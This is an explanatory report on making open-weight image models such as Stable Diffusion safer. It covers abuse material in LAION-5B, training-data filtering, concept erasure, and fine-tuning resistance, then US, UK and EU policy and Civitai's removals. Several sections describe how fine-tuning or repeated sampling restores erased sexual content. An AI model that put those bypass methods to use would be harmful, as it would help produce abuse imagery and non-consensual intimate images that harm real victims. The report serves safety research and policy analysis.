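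## Can an image model be made safer before its weights are released?

A developer cannot patch weights that people have already downloaded, so a lasting safeguard has to be in the weights on the day of release. The developer can filter the training data so that the model never learns from certain pictures. It can also alter the trained model to stop it producing a given kind of content, which is called concept erasure, and try to make the model resist fine-tuning that would bring the content back. The first versions of Stable Diffusion had very little protection of this kind. In December 2023, the public learned that the dataset used to train them included links to photographs of real child abuse.

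### Abuse material in LAION-5B

LAION-5B is a list of about 5.8 billion links to pictures, so anyone who trains a model on it has to download them. Thiel (2023), in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*, searched the list for child sexual abuse material. He mainly compared hashes, short fingerprints computed from a picture, with child-protection groups' records of known abuse images. According to the Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse*, no researcher had to view the pictures, and a Canadian child-protection centre confirmed matches where it could.

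O'Brien and Hadero (2023) reported in *Top AI image generators are getting trained on thousands of illegal pictures* that Thiel had found more than 3,200 suspected child abuse images. Until then, researchers had thought that image models produced abuse material only by combining adult pornography with ordinary photographs of children. Thiel thought the real abuse images probably influenced the models too, partly because some victims appeared repeatedly.

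Nobody has measured that influence. Thiel found 1,008 confirmed or likely cases, about one in every 5.8 million links, so the combination of the two ordinary ingredients probably matters much more. Deleting the abuse images is necessary for the victims' sake, but in that case it does little to change what a model can produce.

LAION withdrew the dataset at once and published a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, in August 2024. LAION (2024) compared hashes of its pictures with more than 16 million hashes from two child-protection organisations and with Thiel's own list. It removed 2,236 links, more than half of which it estimated no longer worked. LAION calls 2,236 an upper limit and says that this refutes claims of many thousands. But the limit applies only to pictures already on those lists, because hashes of this kind cannot match a new picture or an altered copy of a known one.

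LAION also concluded that automatic filters alone were not reliable enough, and it removed far more than the known matches. The milder of its two new versions drops 65 million links that looked suspicious, about 29,000 for every link on the hash lists. The stricter version drops 176 million, or 3% of the dataset, to remove most sexual content. Because the deletions are so large, people with an old copy can delete every link missing from the new list without learning which ones were illegal.

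None of this changed the models already trained. ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say* reports that Thiel called for the withdrawal of these "tainted models". Runway removed Stable Diffusion 1.5 from Hugging Face the day before LAION's announcement, calling this the planned retirement of old code. But version 1.5 was still a popular download there in early 2025, so other copies must have replaced Runway's.

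### What Stability AI removed from version 2.0

A year before Thiel's report, Stability AI had tried to avoid including both children and sexual content in the same model. When it released version 2.0 in November 2022, Mostaque told users that an open model could not safely contain both, so the company had to "get rid of the kids or get rid of the NSFW" ("not safe for work", here meaning sexual content). The Decoder's *Stable Diffusion v2 removes NSFW images and causes protests* reported his explanation and the anger that followed.

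The company used LAION's classifier, which scores each picture from 0 to 1 by how likely it is to be explicit. Hugging Face's *Stable Diffusion v2-1-base Model Card* gives the cut-off for version 2.0 as 0.1. That is very strict, since a picture could fail even if its score meant it was probably harmless.

The filter rejected many ordinary photographs of people. Stability AI acknowledged in *Stable Diffusion v2.1 and DreamStudio Updates 7-Dec 22* (2022) that it "dramatically cut down on the number of people in the dataset", so users had to work harder to get good pictures of people. Images of buildings, wildlife and landscapes improved.

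About two weeks after version 2.0, Stability AI released version 2.1. It had trained the existing model further with a looser filter, using a cut-off of 0.98. The smaller of the two main models received 220,000 extra training steps, after 1.4 million under the strict filter. The company said the looser filter still removed adult content and raised fewer false alarms. But the filter probably let a good deal of sexual content back in, because LAION later needed a cut-off of 0.45 to remove most of it.

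### Three generations of Stable Diffusion

Kamachee and colleagues treated version 2 as a test of whether filtering reduces misuse. For each of three generations of the model, they counted the fine-tuned variants on Civitai that carried a sexual tag and reported the ratio of sexual to other variants. Dividing the count by the ratio gives the number of other variants.

| Generation | Sexual variants | Ratio of sexual to other | Other variants (approx.) | Sexual share of all variants |
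|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.x | 37,075 | 0.49 | 75,700 | 33% |
| 2.x | 186 | 0.20 | 930 | 17% |
| XL (July 2023) | 19,015 | 0.69 | 27,600 | 41% |

Searches for sexual pictures on the site showed the same pattern, returning at least 179,345 results for 1.x, 128 for 2.x and at least 300,000 for XL. Kamachee and colleagues conclude that filtering is strongly associated with less sexual use, but add that changes in the model's design and users' preferences may have contributed.

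The number of sexual variants fell 99.5%, from 37,075 to 186, but this greatly overstates what the filter did, because few people adapted version 2 for any purpose. Sexual variants fell by a factor of 199, but other variants also fell by a factor of 81. The first generation had 0.49 sexual variants for every other variant. At that ratio, version 2's 930 other variants would have come with about 456 sexual ones. It had 59% fewer than that, which is still a substantial reduction.

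The comparison would understate the filter's effect if the filter drove users away, and there is some evidence that it did. Kamachee and colleagues quote a Reddit user who wrote that people had abandoned version 2.0 because it could not generate sexual content. The shortage of images of people in the training data also made the model worse for users who had no interest in such content.

In version 2, Stability AI also replaced OpenAI's text encoder with one trained by LAION. Mostaque said that OpenAI's encoder had learned the names of many celebrities and artists and the new one had not, so prompts asking for a particular artist's style stopped working. The Algorithmic Bridge's *Stable Diffusion 2 Is Not What Users Expected—Or Wanted* blames the company for removing the names from the captions, and says that this angered users the most. Whichever account is right, the loss of artists' names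 did not result from filtering out sexual pictures.

Existing add-ons did not work with version 2, but this cannot fully explain its loss of users, because they did not work with XL either, and people still made more than 46,000 variants of XL. Loosening the filter in version 2.1 did not bring many users back. The filter probably drove some users away from version 2, but the available evidence cannot separate its effect from that of the new encoder.

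Even if the filter drove away everyone who wanted sexual pictures, it may not have reduced the number of such pictures. Those users could go back to version 1.5, which was about a month old and already on their disks. Civitai's counts show which model people adapted, but not how many abusive images they would have made without the filter. A strict filter on the first release, in August 2022, would have been a better test, since users had no comparable open model to use instead.

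### An experiment with children removed

Creţu, Kireev and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation*, avoided these problems by training their own pairs of models with the Stable Diffusion 1.x design. They trained one model in each pair on a full dataset and the other on the same dataset after filtering, and kept everything else the same, so any difference within a pair came from the filter.

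They removed images of children, whereas Stability AI had removed sexual content. "A person under 18" is easier to define than sexual conduct, and child-safety organisations recommend keeping images of children out of any dataset that contains adult sexual material. OpenAI, Meta and Google have pledged to follow those organisations' recommendations.

Testing with real abuse material would be illegal and wrong, so the researchers used images of a child wearing glasses as a harmless stand-in. The filtered model could learn about glasses from pictures of adults. The experiment measured how easily someone could still get the model to generate a child wearing them.

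The first difficulty was finding the pictures that showed children. Creţu and colleagues tried more than 20 automatic detectors, which examined the picture, the caption or both. The best found 93.9% of the pictures with children in a test set. At that rate, it would miss about 8.5 million such pictures in a dataset of 2 billion, of which 7% show children.

The same detector wrongly flagged 35% of the test pictures without children. It removed 27% of a dataset of 2.3 million pictures, although only about 7% showed a child, so roughly three-quarters of the removals were mistakes. Processing a dataset of 2 billion pictures one at a time would take at least ten years. A large company could split the work among many chips, but a small developer might struggle to pay for them.

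### How many tries does a filter cost?

Creţu and colleagues measured protection by the number of tries needed for a 95% chance of at least one success. Suppose each try succeeds with probability r, independently of the others. All n tries fail with probability (1 − r)^n, so the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − r)^n

With r = 0.20, 13 tries give a 1 − 0.8^13 = 94.5% chance of at least one success, just short of the 95% target, and 14 tries give 95.6%. With r = 0.02, it takes 149 tries, or about 12 minutes at five seconds per picture. The number of tries needed is roughly 3 divided by r, so making success ten times rarer makes the search about ten times longer.

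People recruited online judged whether the generated pictures showed a child wearing glasses. For the filtered model trained on the smaller dataset, 12 tries were enough, which implies that r was still about 0.22 to 0.24. For the filtered model trained on the larger dataset, which had 34 million pictures before filtering, nine tries were enough. The filter had left about half a million pictures of children in that dataset, compared with about 10,000 in the smaller one. Creţu and colleagues therefore expect filtering to do even less for commercial models, which are trained on billions of pictures. Filtering did make the children in the generated pictures look at least six years older on average.

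Fine-tuning then removed almost all of the protection. After 15 minutes of extra training on one data-centre chip, the filtered model needed at most one more try than the unfiltered model.

A better detector would not have solved this. Creţu and colleagues imitated a perfect filter by testing Stable Diffusion 1.4 on a Pokémon that first appeared after the model was trained, so the training data could not have included it. No prompt produced the character. After fine-tuning, the model showed it wearing glasses in 87 of 100 pictures. They conclude that filtering gives limited protection to hosted models and none to open ones.

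That conclusion may be a little harsh for hosted models. The Pokémon test suggests that a perfect filter could stop people who only write prompts, and a company can also count a user's failed attempts and close the account. Glasses are also an imperfect stand-in for abuse material, which is more complex than a small addition to a face. Creţu and colleagues acknowledge that a model's ability to produce one may not match its ability to produce the other. This could make their results either too pessimistic or too optimistic.

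The experiment is less informative about NCII of adults, because removing children from the training data does not protect adults. Protecting them would require the developer to remove sexual content or people in general. An earlier team removed all people from a training dataset and could not get the model to generate any, but few customers would want an image model with that limitation.

Milder filters also have side effects. After children were filtered out of the training images, one of the models had more trouble drawing playgrounds. Both models drew older-looking mothers, probably because many pictures of young mothers include a child. A more careful detector fixed some of these problems but created others.

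### Erasing a concept from a finished model

A developer who has already trained a model and then decides to filter its training data has to train it again from the start. Concept erasure takes much less compute because it makes a relatively small change to the existing weights.

One well-known method, Erased Stable Diffusion, uses the same two noise estimates that steer ordinary generation, one with the prompt and one without. The developer trains the model to respond to an unwanted prompt by moving away from it:

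new estimate = estimate without prompt − η × (estimate with prompt − estimate without prompt)

Here η sets the strength of the push. If the original model estimates 0.20 without the prompt and 0.24 with it, and η is 1, the developer trains the model to output 0.20 − 0.04 = 0.16. A prompt for nudity then steers the picture away from nudity. Other methods change only the cross-attention layers, where the text influences the picture.

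*CoreUnlearn* (2026) compares several erasure methods by counting exposed body parts in a model's pictures. The unaltered model's pictures contained 815. A method called UCE cut this to 97, while four others left between 251 and 375. These totals measure nudity only loosely, since 470 of the original 815 were armpits, bellies and feet. UCE cut the count of women's breasts, genitals and buttocks from 299 to 43, a reduction of 86%, about the same as the 88% for all body parts. Accuracy on content that UCE was supposed to preserve fell from 54.89 to 51.61.

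Image models trained to avoid a concept still produce some unwanted pictures because people can describe the same concept in many ways. Developers often try to erase nudity by training against only the word "nudity", so other descriptions may still produce it. *A Concept is More Than a Word* (2026) proposes training against varied sets of prompts instead.

Tests of erasure can also mislead because each picture starts from a grid of random noise. A prompt that fails with one starting grid may succeed with another, so testing a single picture per prompt can make erasure look more reliable than it is. *Weeding Out Bad Seeds* (2026) used 20 starting grids for each prompt, and five people checked 20,000 pictures from ten methods. The lowest failure rates came from adding a new procedure, designed for this problem, to two existing erasure methods. But anyone running a model at home can try as many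 starting grids as they like, and if erasure failed 2% of the time, 149 tries would give them about a 95% chance of getting the erased content at least once.

Fine-tuning is again the bigger problem. Kamachee and colleagues describe most current erasure methods as brittle, because unusual prompts or a small amount of fine-tuning can partly reverse them. The model was usually trained on the unwanted pictures before the erasure, and much of what it learned from them probably remains in the weights. Mostaque said in 2022 that removing something from a trained model was difficult and adding it was much easier.

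### Making a model resist fine-tuning

Some researchers therefore try to make the erased content hard to relearn. In a common approach, the developer simulates an attack by fine-tuning a copy of the model on the unwanted content, observes how the weights change, and adjusts the original so that the same fine-tuning would work poorly. The developer also keeps training the model on ordinary pictures so that users can still teach it their own drawings.

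Kamachee and colleagues cite a 2025 method by Amro Abdalla and others that withstood up to 2,500 steps of fine-tuning on sexual content while leaving the model able to learn harmless pictures. DreamBooth needs about 1,000 steps to teach a model one new subject, so this kind of resistance could block a typical small fine-tuning job.

It would be a much weaker barrier to somebody who kept fine-tuning. Creţu and colleagues ran 5,000 steps in 16 minutes, so 2,500 steps would take eight minutes at that speed, though this is only a rough guide because steps vary in how many pictures they use. They argue that misusing a safe open model should take about as much computation as training one from scratch. For Stable Diffusion that would be about 150,000 chip-hours, hundreds of thousands of times more than their own fine-tuning took.

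Rehearsal also protects only against the kinds of fine-tuning that the developer thought of. If one person gets past this protection, everyone else can download the resulting file without repeating the work.

### What developers disclose

The model card for version 2 is unusually informative because it lists the classifier, the cut-offs and the number of training steps at each cut-off. Calling a dataset "filtered" means little without such figures, because cut-offs of 0.1 and 0.98 both count as filtering but produce very different datasets.

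Stability AI published less about XL, and its technical report on the model gave no details about sexual content in the training data. Kamachee and colleagues infer from XL's popularity for generating such content that the company had resumed including it. In December 2023, five months after XL came out, Stability AI told O'Brien and Hadero that it hosted only filtered versions of Stable Diffusion and removed unsafe content before it reached the models. Both the inference and the company's statement could be true if the filter for XL was loose, but outsiders cannot check.

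A filter's cut-off would still not show how the model behaves after someone modifies it. Kamachee and colleagues want developers to test this before release by fine-tuning their own models on harmful content and reporting the results. None of the ten popular open video models they examined came with such a test.

Stability AI never claimed that the filter in version 2.0 was permanent. When people accused Mostaque of censorship, he pointed out that they could fine-tune the sexual content back in. He compared the model to a pizza base to which users could add their own toppings.

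### Casual and determined users

Kamachee and colleagues agree with Creţu and colleagues, whom they cite, on the central technical fact that a filtered model can learn what its developer left out if it is fine-tuned enough. Abdalla worked on both the fine-tuning-resistant method and the Creţu study. The disagreement is mostly about whom a safeguard has to stop.

Creţu and colleagues are concerned with people who seek child abuse material. These people already break the law, share tools and costs with one another, and may be willing to wait days for a result, so a safeguard that delays them by an hour does almost nothing to stop them.

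Kamachee and colleagues are also concerned with NCII, where many offenders are teenagers with little technical skill. They compare the problem to online piracy. Determined people can always find a pirated film, but a study cited in the paper found that removing pirate links from search results raised legal sales by 11 to 14%. If a small obstacle changes behaviour that much, a model that needs hours of preparation could spare a good number of victims.

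The comparison with piracy is imperfect, because a frustrated film pirate can buy the film, while a teenager whose first tool fails may look for another. Still, Kamachee and colleagues are probably right that an imperfect obstacle can be worth having, at least where no easier tool exists. Filtering and erasure lower the model's quality somewhat, and version 2.0 shows that the loss can be large if the filter is crude. Version 2.1 suggests that a company under pressure from its users may give up much of the protection within weeks.

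The two groups of users are also connected, because many casual offenders pay a website to run a model for them. The website's operator has a commercial reason to spend a day fine-tuning a protected model, and can then serve thousands of customers who would not have spent an hour on it. Safeguards in the weights will do much more against casual misuse if hosting sites also remove the altered models and somebody closes the websites that run them.

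## How have governments and hosting sites responded?

In September 2022, a month after Stable Diffusion came out, Anna Eshoo, a Democrat who represented part of Silicon Valley in the US House, wrote to Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, and Alondra Nelson, who ran the White House science office. She urged them to use any powers they had, including export controls, against this release and similar ones. Her critics answered that governments should punish people who misuse a tool rather than restrict the tool itself. Legislators have since tried both approaches, but the hosting site Civitai removed models of real people largely under pressure from payment companies.

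### Eshoo's letter

Most of Eshoo's factual claims hold up. In the copy kept by Vote Smart, she wrote that users had posted generated pictures of violently beaten Asian women in chat rooms, and that several 4chan threads were devoted to pornography made with the model, some of it showing real people. CSET, a technology-policy centre at Georgetown University, gave a similar account at the time, reporting that people quickly built versions without the safety filter and shared sexual pictures on 4chan and Reddit. Eshoo also thought it "plausible and probable" that users had made sexual images of real children. She offered no evidence for this, but child-protection analysts have since found thousands of AI-generated abuse images.

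Her claim that Stability AI took "no discernable steps" against misuse before the release is wrong, and she contradicts it two paragraphs later by mentioning the licence and the filter. She could fairly have called these measures weak. She also cites reports that the company released the model to raise money. It did announce a large funding round in October, but it had other reasons for publishing the weights.

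Eshoo then argued that AI models are "dual-use", like nuclear information and materials, which can produce energy or atrocities. The United States already uses export controls to restrict some dual-use technical data, so she asked the White House to investigate whether the same powers could cover unsafe models.

The comparison with nuclear weapons works better for the dangers than for the remedy. A nuclear weapon requires enriched uranium or plutonium, which are scarce, can be tracked and take large plants to produce, whereas anyone can copy a four-gigabyte file for almost nothing. The file is more like nuclear information than nuclear material, and governments have found information much harder to contain.

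Export controls were also poorly suited to the harm she described. They restrict what crosses a border, but a man who makes sexual pictures of a colleague usually lives in the same country as his victim. An export control would in practice have banned publication, since nobody can put a file on the open internet for Americans only. But American export rules generally exempt software and technology already published without restriction. The model's developers were in Munich and London, although Hugging Face, the download site, was an American company.

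Eshoo did not oppose wide access in itself. She praised Stability AI's aim of democratising AI and was promoting a national research cloud, which would give academics computing power under some supervision. In October 2022 she sent a second letter to the same two offices, this time about AI and biological threats. According to DataGuidance, she cited Stable Diffusion in it as a warning of what happens when developers release models without safeguards. The White House never put export controls on Stable Diffusion.

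### The case against restricting the tool

Ryan Khurana answered Eshoo in the Foundation for American Innovation's *The Moral Panic Over Open-Source Generative AI* (2022). He worked for WOMBO, a generative AI company, so he had a commercial interest. He argued that every general-purpose tool has bad uses, and that American policy had succeeded for decades by not restricting such tools in advance. The internet carries illegal material without a gatekeeper, and the First Amendment protects much speech that people find repugnant. He concluded that the law should act against people only after they have done something illegal.

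He compared Stable Diffusion to Photoshop and iMovie. He also pointed to its benefits: within two months, developers had built many new products on Stability AI's hosted version, and others had used the code to reproduce many of DALL-E 2's features far more cheaply. The same technology could help detect harmful pictures.

Punishing offenders works only if someone can find them, which is hard when they run the model at home. The comparison with Photoshop is also weak, because Photoshop takes skill and time, which had limited how many people made convincing fakes. Khurana would hold only the user responsible "unless that tool was intentionally made to enable such harm". This useful exception would not cover Stable Diffusion, but it could cover an add-on trained to produce abuse images or a website that exists to undress women in photographs. Britain and the European Union later made roughly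 the same distinction.

Stability AI made a more elaborate case when Congress took up AI in 2023. Its submission to a House committee, *Implications of AI for the Creative Process*, compared the company's models to paintbrushes and Photoshop and argued that the user decides what to make. In May that year, Mostaque wrote to a Senate subcommittee with three broader arguments and attached a paper setting them out (Stability AI, 2023).

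The first was transparency. Outsiders can inspect an open model, find its risks and develop safeguards, whereas with a closed one they have to trust the developer. This has partly proved true. Rando and colleagues worked out what the safety filter covered because they had its files, and Thiel found abuse material in LAION-5B because the list of links was public. But Thiel's discovery depended on open data, which many developers of open-weight models withhold. Neither discovery changed the copies of the model people already had.

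The second argument was that open models help competition, because they let small companies build products without paying for training and let businesses keep their data private. The evidence since 2022 mostly supports this, at least for images, where open models have given businesses a cheap alternative to the leading hosted models.

The third was resilience, meaning that American institutions should not depend on a handful of suppliers for essential technology. The company cited Linux, the open operating system that runs on US Navy ships, and predicted that open models would help keep critical AI in the hands of American companies with American values. That prediction has held up poorly, since most of the developers now publishing leading open image models are Chinese, and by 2026 some members of Congress saw open models as a cause of dependence.

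Stability AI accepted that "extremely powerful models may require additional safeguards." It suggested that cloud companies report very large training runs and that the government set security guidelines for developers of the riskiest models. Neither measure would have affected Stable Diffusion, which was small and cheap to train and, in the company's view, did not pose the same danger.

### The 2024 report on open weights

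The US government took up the question seriously after language models had become the main concern. In October 2023 President Biden ordered a study of models with public weights, which the Commerce Department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) carried out. The NTIA received 332 public comments and published its findings in July 2024 as *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*.

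NTIA compared three policies: restricting the release of weights, monitoring the risks, and promoting openness. It recommended monitoring, concluding that the evidence did not justify restrictions but did not rule out a future need for them. A ban would slow safety research and might push developers abroad. Some commenters also argued that the First Amendment protected the publication of weights, as some courts had held for open-source software.

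Monitoring was supposed to prepare the government to act quickly. For each danger, officials would choose measurable signs of risk, set thresholds for them, and decide in advance what to do if a model crossed one. NTIA also wanted them to track the "policymaking runway", its term for how long a capability takes to reach open models after it appears in the best closed ones. Restrictions work best during that period, because nobody can fully remove a capability from open models once one of them has it. For image quality, the runway is now about ten months, if the lag on Artificial Analysis's leaderboard is a fair guide.

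NTIA was much less uncertain about sexual images. It found that open models add to the risk of AI-generated child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate imagery, beyond the risk from closed models and older software. It named Stable Diffusion 1.5 as a model that could produce child sexual abuse material directly. But it also noted that the fake sexual pictures of Taylor Swift that spread in early 2024 came from a closed model.

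NTIA's firmest evidence of harm concerned CSAM and NCII, which fell outside its official subject. Biden's order covered models with at least tens of billions of weights that could pose a serious security risk, such as by helping people make biological weapons. Stable Diffusion 1.5 has fewer than a billion weights. NTIA knew of no open image model above 10 billion at the time, and it acknowledged that a restriction based on size would miss the models used to make CSAM and NCII. Some open image models are now much larger, but people still use the small ones to make this material.

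NTIA also admitted that the government lacked the capacity to monitor and respond to many of these risks. Carrying out its advice therefore required new staff and money, which the next administration did not have to provide.

### From monitoring to promotion

President Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office in January 2025. In its AI Action Plan, published that July, his administration chose the third of NTIA's options and told agencies to encourage open-source and open-weight AI. It did so partly because it wanted American models to become the standard that other countries build on.

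In 2026 the administration became more worried about what the strongest models could do and drew up a voluntary framework for vetting advanced models for cybersecurity risks, but it largely exempted open-weight models. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) cited three unnamed people familiar with the policy, who said the framework would concentrate on top products from companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026) described the exemption as covering open-weight models made by American companies. The administration finalised the framework in August but had not published it when *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (CBS News, 2026) appeared in September, so outsiders could not check the exact terms.

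Exempting open models makes some sense if they are less capable than the best closed ones. It makes less sense as a rule about risk, because a company can fix or withdraw a hosted model after a bad test result, while a test of an open-weight model has to come before release to be of much use.

The government eventually applied export controls, the power Eshoo had asked about, to hosted AI models rather than open ones. The Biden administration planned a rule requiring licences to export the weights of powerful closed models, as the House China Select Committee noted in a letter to the commerce secretary. The final version, published in January 2025, did not restrict open weights, and the Trump administration scrapped it that May. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department put export controls on two new Anthropic models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. A news report reproduced by Rep. Sam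 Liccardo's office described the order as essentially forcing both models offline.

Four members of Congress from both parties demanded to know the legal basis and technical evidence for the order, according to the Office of Rep. Sam Liccardo's *Bipartisan Members of Congress Seek Transparency on Frontier AI Export Controls* (2026). They also worried about the precedent for other developers. The order could take effect because Anthropic ran the models on servers it controlled. The same order would not have affected copies of Stable Diffusion. The lawyer Joe Khawam argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (2026) that developers lose control once they publish weights, and that export controls can still help only at certain chokepoints.

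### Chinese models and the House chairs' report

By late 2026, Congress's main worry about open weights was who had made them. On 20 November, two Republican committee chairs, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, published the results of a seven-month investigation into American companies' use of Chinese models. In the foreword, they compared these models to network equipment from the Chinese company Huawei (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026). American carriers had bought Huawei's equipment because it was cheap and worked, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove equipment made by Huawei and another Chinese company, ZTE.

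The investigators learned in unusual detail how companies use such models. Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on servers in the United States, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). Chinese models help it handle about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and one of them summarises roughly 250,000 support cases and calls daily. The delivery company DoorDash had deployed 25 Chinese model families that each cost at least $5,000 to run. Neither company had paid a Chinese developer, so sales figures are a poor measure of how widely American firms use these models.

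The chairs argued that models would be harder to remove than Huawei's radios. People can adapt a downloaded model, rename it and build it into other products without having to disclose where it came from. DoorDash estimated that replacing one model embedded in a larger system could take six months.

Open weights also make users less dependent on the developer. A phone network needs its supplier for parts and updates, but a downloaded model keeps working even if its developer closes or Beijing bars exports, and the user loses only future versions. The committees acknowledged that running the models in the United States greatly reduces the risk of sending customers' data to China. Their concern about hidden behaviour is harder to answer, because a company cannot tell what a model was trained to do by reading its weights.

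The chairs also warned about misuse. They reported that the Chinese company Zhipu had published a model that could build complete cyberattack tools, according to an American developer. The developer rated it about as capable at this as a model its industry had considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. Removing the Zhipu model's safeguards would cost a few thousand dollars in computing. Eshoo had made the same complaint about Stable Diffusion's filter, which cost nothing to remove.

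Eshoo wanted fewer unsafe releases, but the chairs want more American ones. Smalley (2026), in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, lists several of their 12 recommendations, including a ban on Chinese models in federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, records of which models a product contains, and an American programme to build open-weight models. Businesses worry that restrictions could go further. Dille (2026), in *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*, reports that in early December the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, urged lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight models, citing lower costs across industries.

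The investigation covered language and coding models, but its recommendations could also affect image generation because Alibaba, whose models Airbnb uses, makes the highest-rated open image model. None of the recommendations Smalley lists deals with sexual images.

### Whom the laws bind

Legislators have dealt with those images separately. Their laws differ mainly in whether they apply to the person who makes or shares a picture, the company that developed the model, or the tool itself. The table gives each law's status in early December 2026.

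| Bound by the law | Law | Main rule | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person who shares; online platforms | TAKE IT DOWN Act, United States | No publishing of NCII, real or generated; platforms must remove it within 48 hours of a valid request | Criminal ban since 19 May 2025; platform duty since 19 May 2026 |
| Person who makes or requests | Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, United Kingdom | No creating or requesting intimate images of an adult without consent | Offence in force since February 2026 |
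| Developer | Act 827 of 2025, Arkansas | Extends rules on sexual deepfakes to developers of the technology | In force since August 2025 |
| Developer | AI Act, European Union | Documentation, copyright and data-summary duties for general-purpose models | Since 2 August 2025; fines possible since 2 August 2026; older models have until 2 August 2027 |
| Tool | Crime and Policing Act 2026, United Kingdom | No making, adapting, possessing or supplying a generator made for CSAM | Passed in spring 2026; an offence can start later than the act itself |
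| Tool | Amendment to the AI Act, European Union | Ban on AI systems for making NCII and CSAM | Agreed in May 2026, with 2 December 2026 as the date for compliance |

Suppose a man trains a downloaded image model on photographs of a colleague, makes sexual pictures of her at home and posts one. The TAKE IT DOWN Act makes the posting a crime punishable by up to two years in prison, or three if the victim is a minor. The victim can also demand that the platform remove the picture. The federal act doesn't cover the pictures he keeps to himself, but British law does, because it makes creating them an offence. The police would rarely learn of pictures he never shares, so the British offence will probably matter most when they search his computer for another reason or when he asks somebody else to make the pictures.

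Laws of this kind have the advantage of applying whichever model someone used to make the picture. They don't apply to the model's developer or the site that hosts the model. The TAKE IT DOWN Act covers pictures and videos, so a platform has to remove a fake intimate picture when the person shown reports it, but it doesn't have to remove the file of weights that produces such pictures.

Arkansas went further than most states, whose deepfake laws rarely mention technology companies. A state can most easily enforce a law like Arkansas's against a company that does business there and knows what its product is for, such as the operator of an undressing website. It is much less clear how a court would treat the developer of a general model that a stranger has modified, especially if the developer is in another country.

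The EU's AI Act reaches developers of general-purpose models wherever they are, if they offer their models in Europe, but it asks little of them about sexual images. The European Commission's guidelines treat an image generator as a general-purpose model if its training took more than 10²³ arithmetic operations. CompVis used 150,000 chip-hours, and an A100 can perform at most about 3.12 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, so the upper limit for Stable Diffusion is

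150,000 × 3,600 × 3.12 × 10¹⁴ ≈ 1.7 × 10²³

Chips rarely run at more than half their maximum speed during training, so the true figure was probably just below the threshold. A model like the one released in 2022 might be exempt from all of these duties, though larger recent models probably are not.

Developers who publish a model's weights, design and instructions under a free and open-source licence are exempt from writing the technical documentation that others must prepare for regulators and business customers. They must still adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. The exemption doesn't cover models that pose a "systemic risk", which the act presumes of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a hundred times the lower threshold. Licences that forbid commercial use don't qualify, and Stability AI's licence for version 3.5 probably doesn't either,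 because it charges larger companies.

The exemption is narrower than it sounds, and it has little effect on non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII). The documents it waives would have described how a developer built a model, but requiring them would not have stopped anyone from fine-tuning that model to produce NCII.

Laws against the tools most closely match how people make abusive images. The British offence covers anything "made or adapted" for creating sexual images of children, including electronic information, and carries up to five years in prison. This wording leaves an ordinary copy of Stable Diffusion legal, because nobody made it for that purpose, but covers a LoRA add-on trained to produce abuse images. Police can therefore act against someone who has such a file before finding any images made with it. Prosecutors will still have to prove what the file was made for, which will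 be harder when it was trained on a mixture of legal material.

The EU ban followed the Grok scandal of January 2026. Members of the European Parliament wanted to prohibit "nudification" systems but exempt those whose providers take effective measures against such use. The provider of a hosted generator can meet that condition by running filters on its server. This is harder for the developer of an open model, because users can remove any built-in safeguards. The AI Act's prohibitions apply to free and open-source systems, but the act distinguishes a finished system, such as a website or app, from a bare model. Regulators could clearly act against an undressing website that runs Stable Diffusion, but it is less certain that they could act against someone who only uploads an add-on. The compliance date passed only days ago, so there is no enforcement record yet.

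### Civitai, the card processors and Hugging Face

None of these laws clearly required hosting sites to remove add-ons that depict real adults, and Civitai allowed them until May 2025. It prohibited sexual pictures of real people but hosted tens of thousands of models that made such pictures easy to produce elsewhere. Civitai was more vulnerable to pressure from the companies that handled its money than to criticism from researchers and journalists.

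That month Civitai told users that its card processor would soon drop it because the processor was unwilling to support a site with AI-generated adult content. On 23 May, the day card payments were due to end, the site banned all models and images of real people, including harmless ones. It said that potential new payment partners required the change and also cited new laws, including the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which President Trump had signed four days earlier. Civitai had to pay for servers and staff, so it could not ignore payment processors the way an anonymous user at home could.

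The ban ended both downloads of the add-on models and their use on Civitai's own website, where people without a suitable graphics card had been able to generate pictures with them. Those users lost access completely unless they found another service.

In July 2025, 404 Media reported that users had re-uploaded more than 5,000 of the models Civitai had removed to Hugging Face, whose rules already forbade sexual content made without the subject's consent. This was probably a small share of the models removed. Hawkins and colleagues counted 34,439 variants tagged "Celebrity" on Civitai at the end of 2024, including almost 2,400 uploaded that December. If uploads continued at that rate, Civitai had about 46,000 by late May 2025, and 5,000 would be roughly one in nine.

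The other eight in nine had not necessarily disappeared. Anyone who had downloaded a model still had it, and the archive that Cui and colleagues examined kept many removed models available. The ban probably affected newcomers most. Before May 2025, a teenager could find a ready-made model by searching for a name on a popular website. Afterwards, he had to know which archive or chat group to look in, or train a model himself.

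That is a real gain, but it came from payment companies, which object to what might damage their business. That overlaps only partly with what harms people, so their pressure is erratic. In the summer of 2025, it led game shops to remove legal adult games. Civitai's users had no way to appeal to the processor, and neither did the women whose likenesses the models reproduced. Those women had been asking for removals for years and could not have cut off the site's income themselves.

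Governments can also push a hosting site out of a country without changing what it hosts. In July 2025 Civitai blocked visitors from the United Kingdom because it did not think it could afford to comply with the Online Safety Act, which requires sites to assess risks and keep children away from pornography. British users who had already downloaded models from the site could still run them.

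## What have courts said about training data and model weights?

Photographers and artists whose work helped train Stable Diffusion have turned to copyright law, since the laws on sexual images don't help them. Their lawsuits raise the questions of whether a developer may copy protected pictures to train a model and whether the finished weights are themselves a copy of those pictures.

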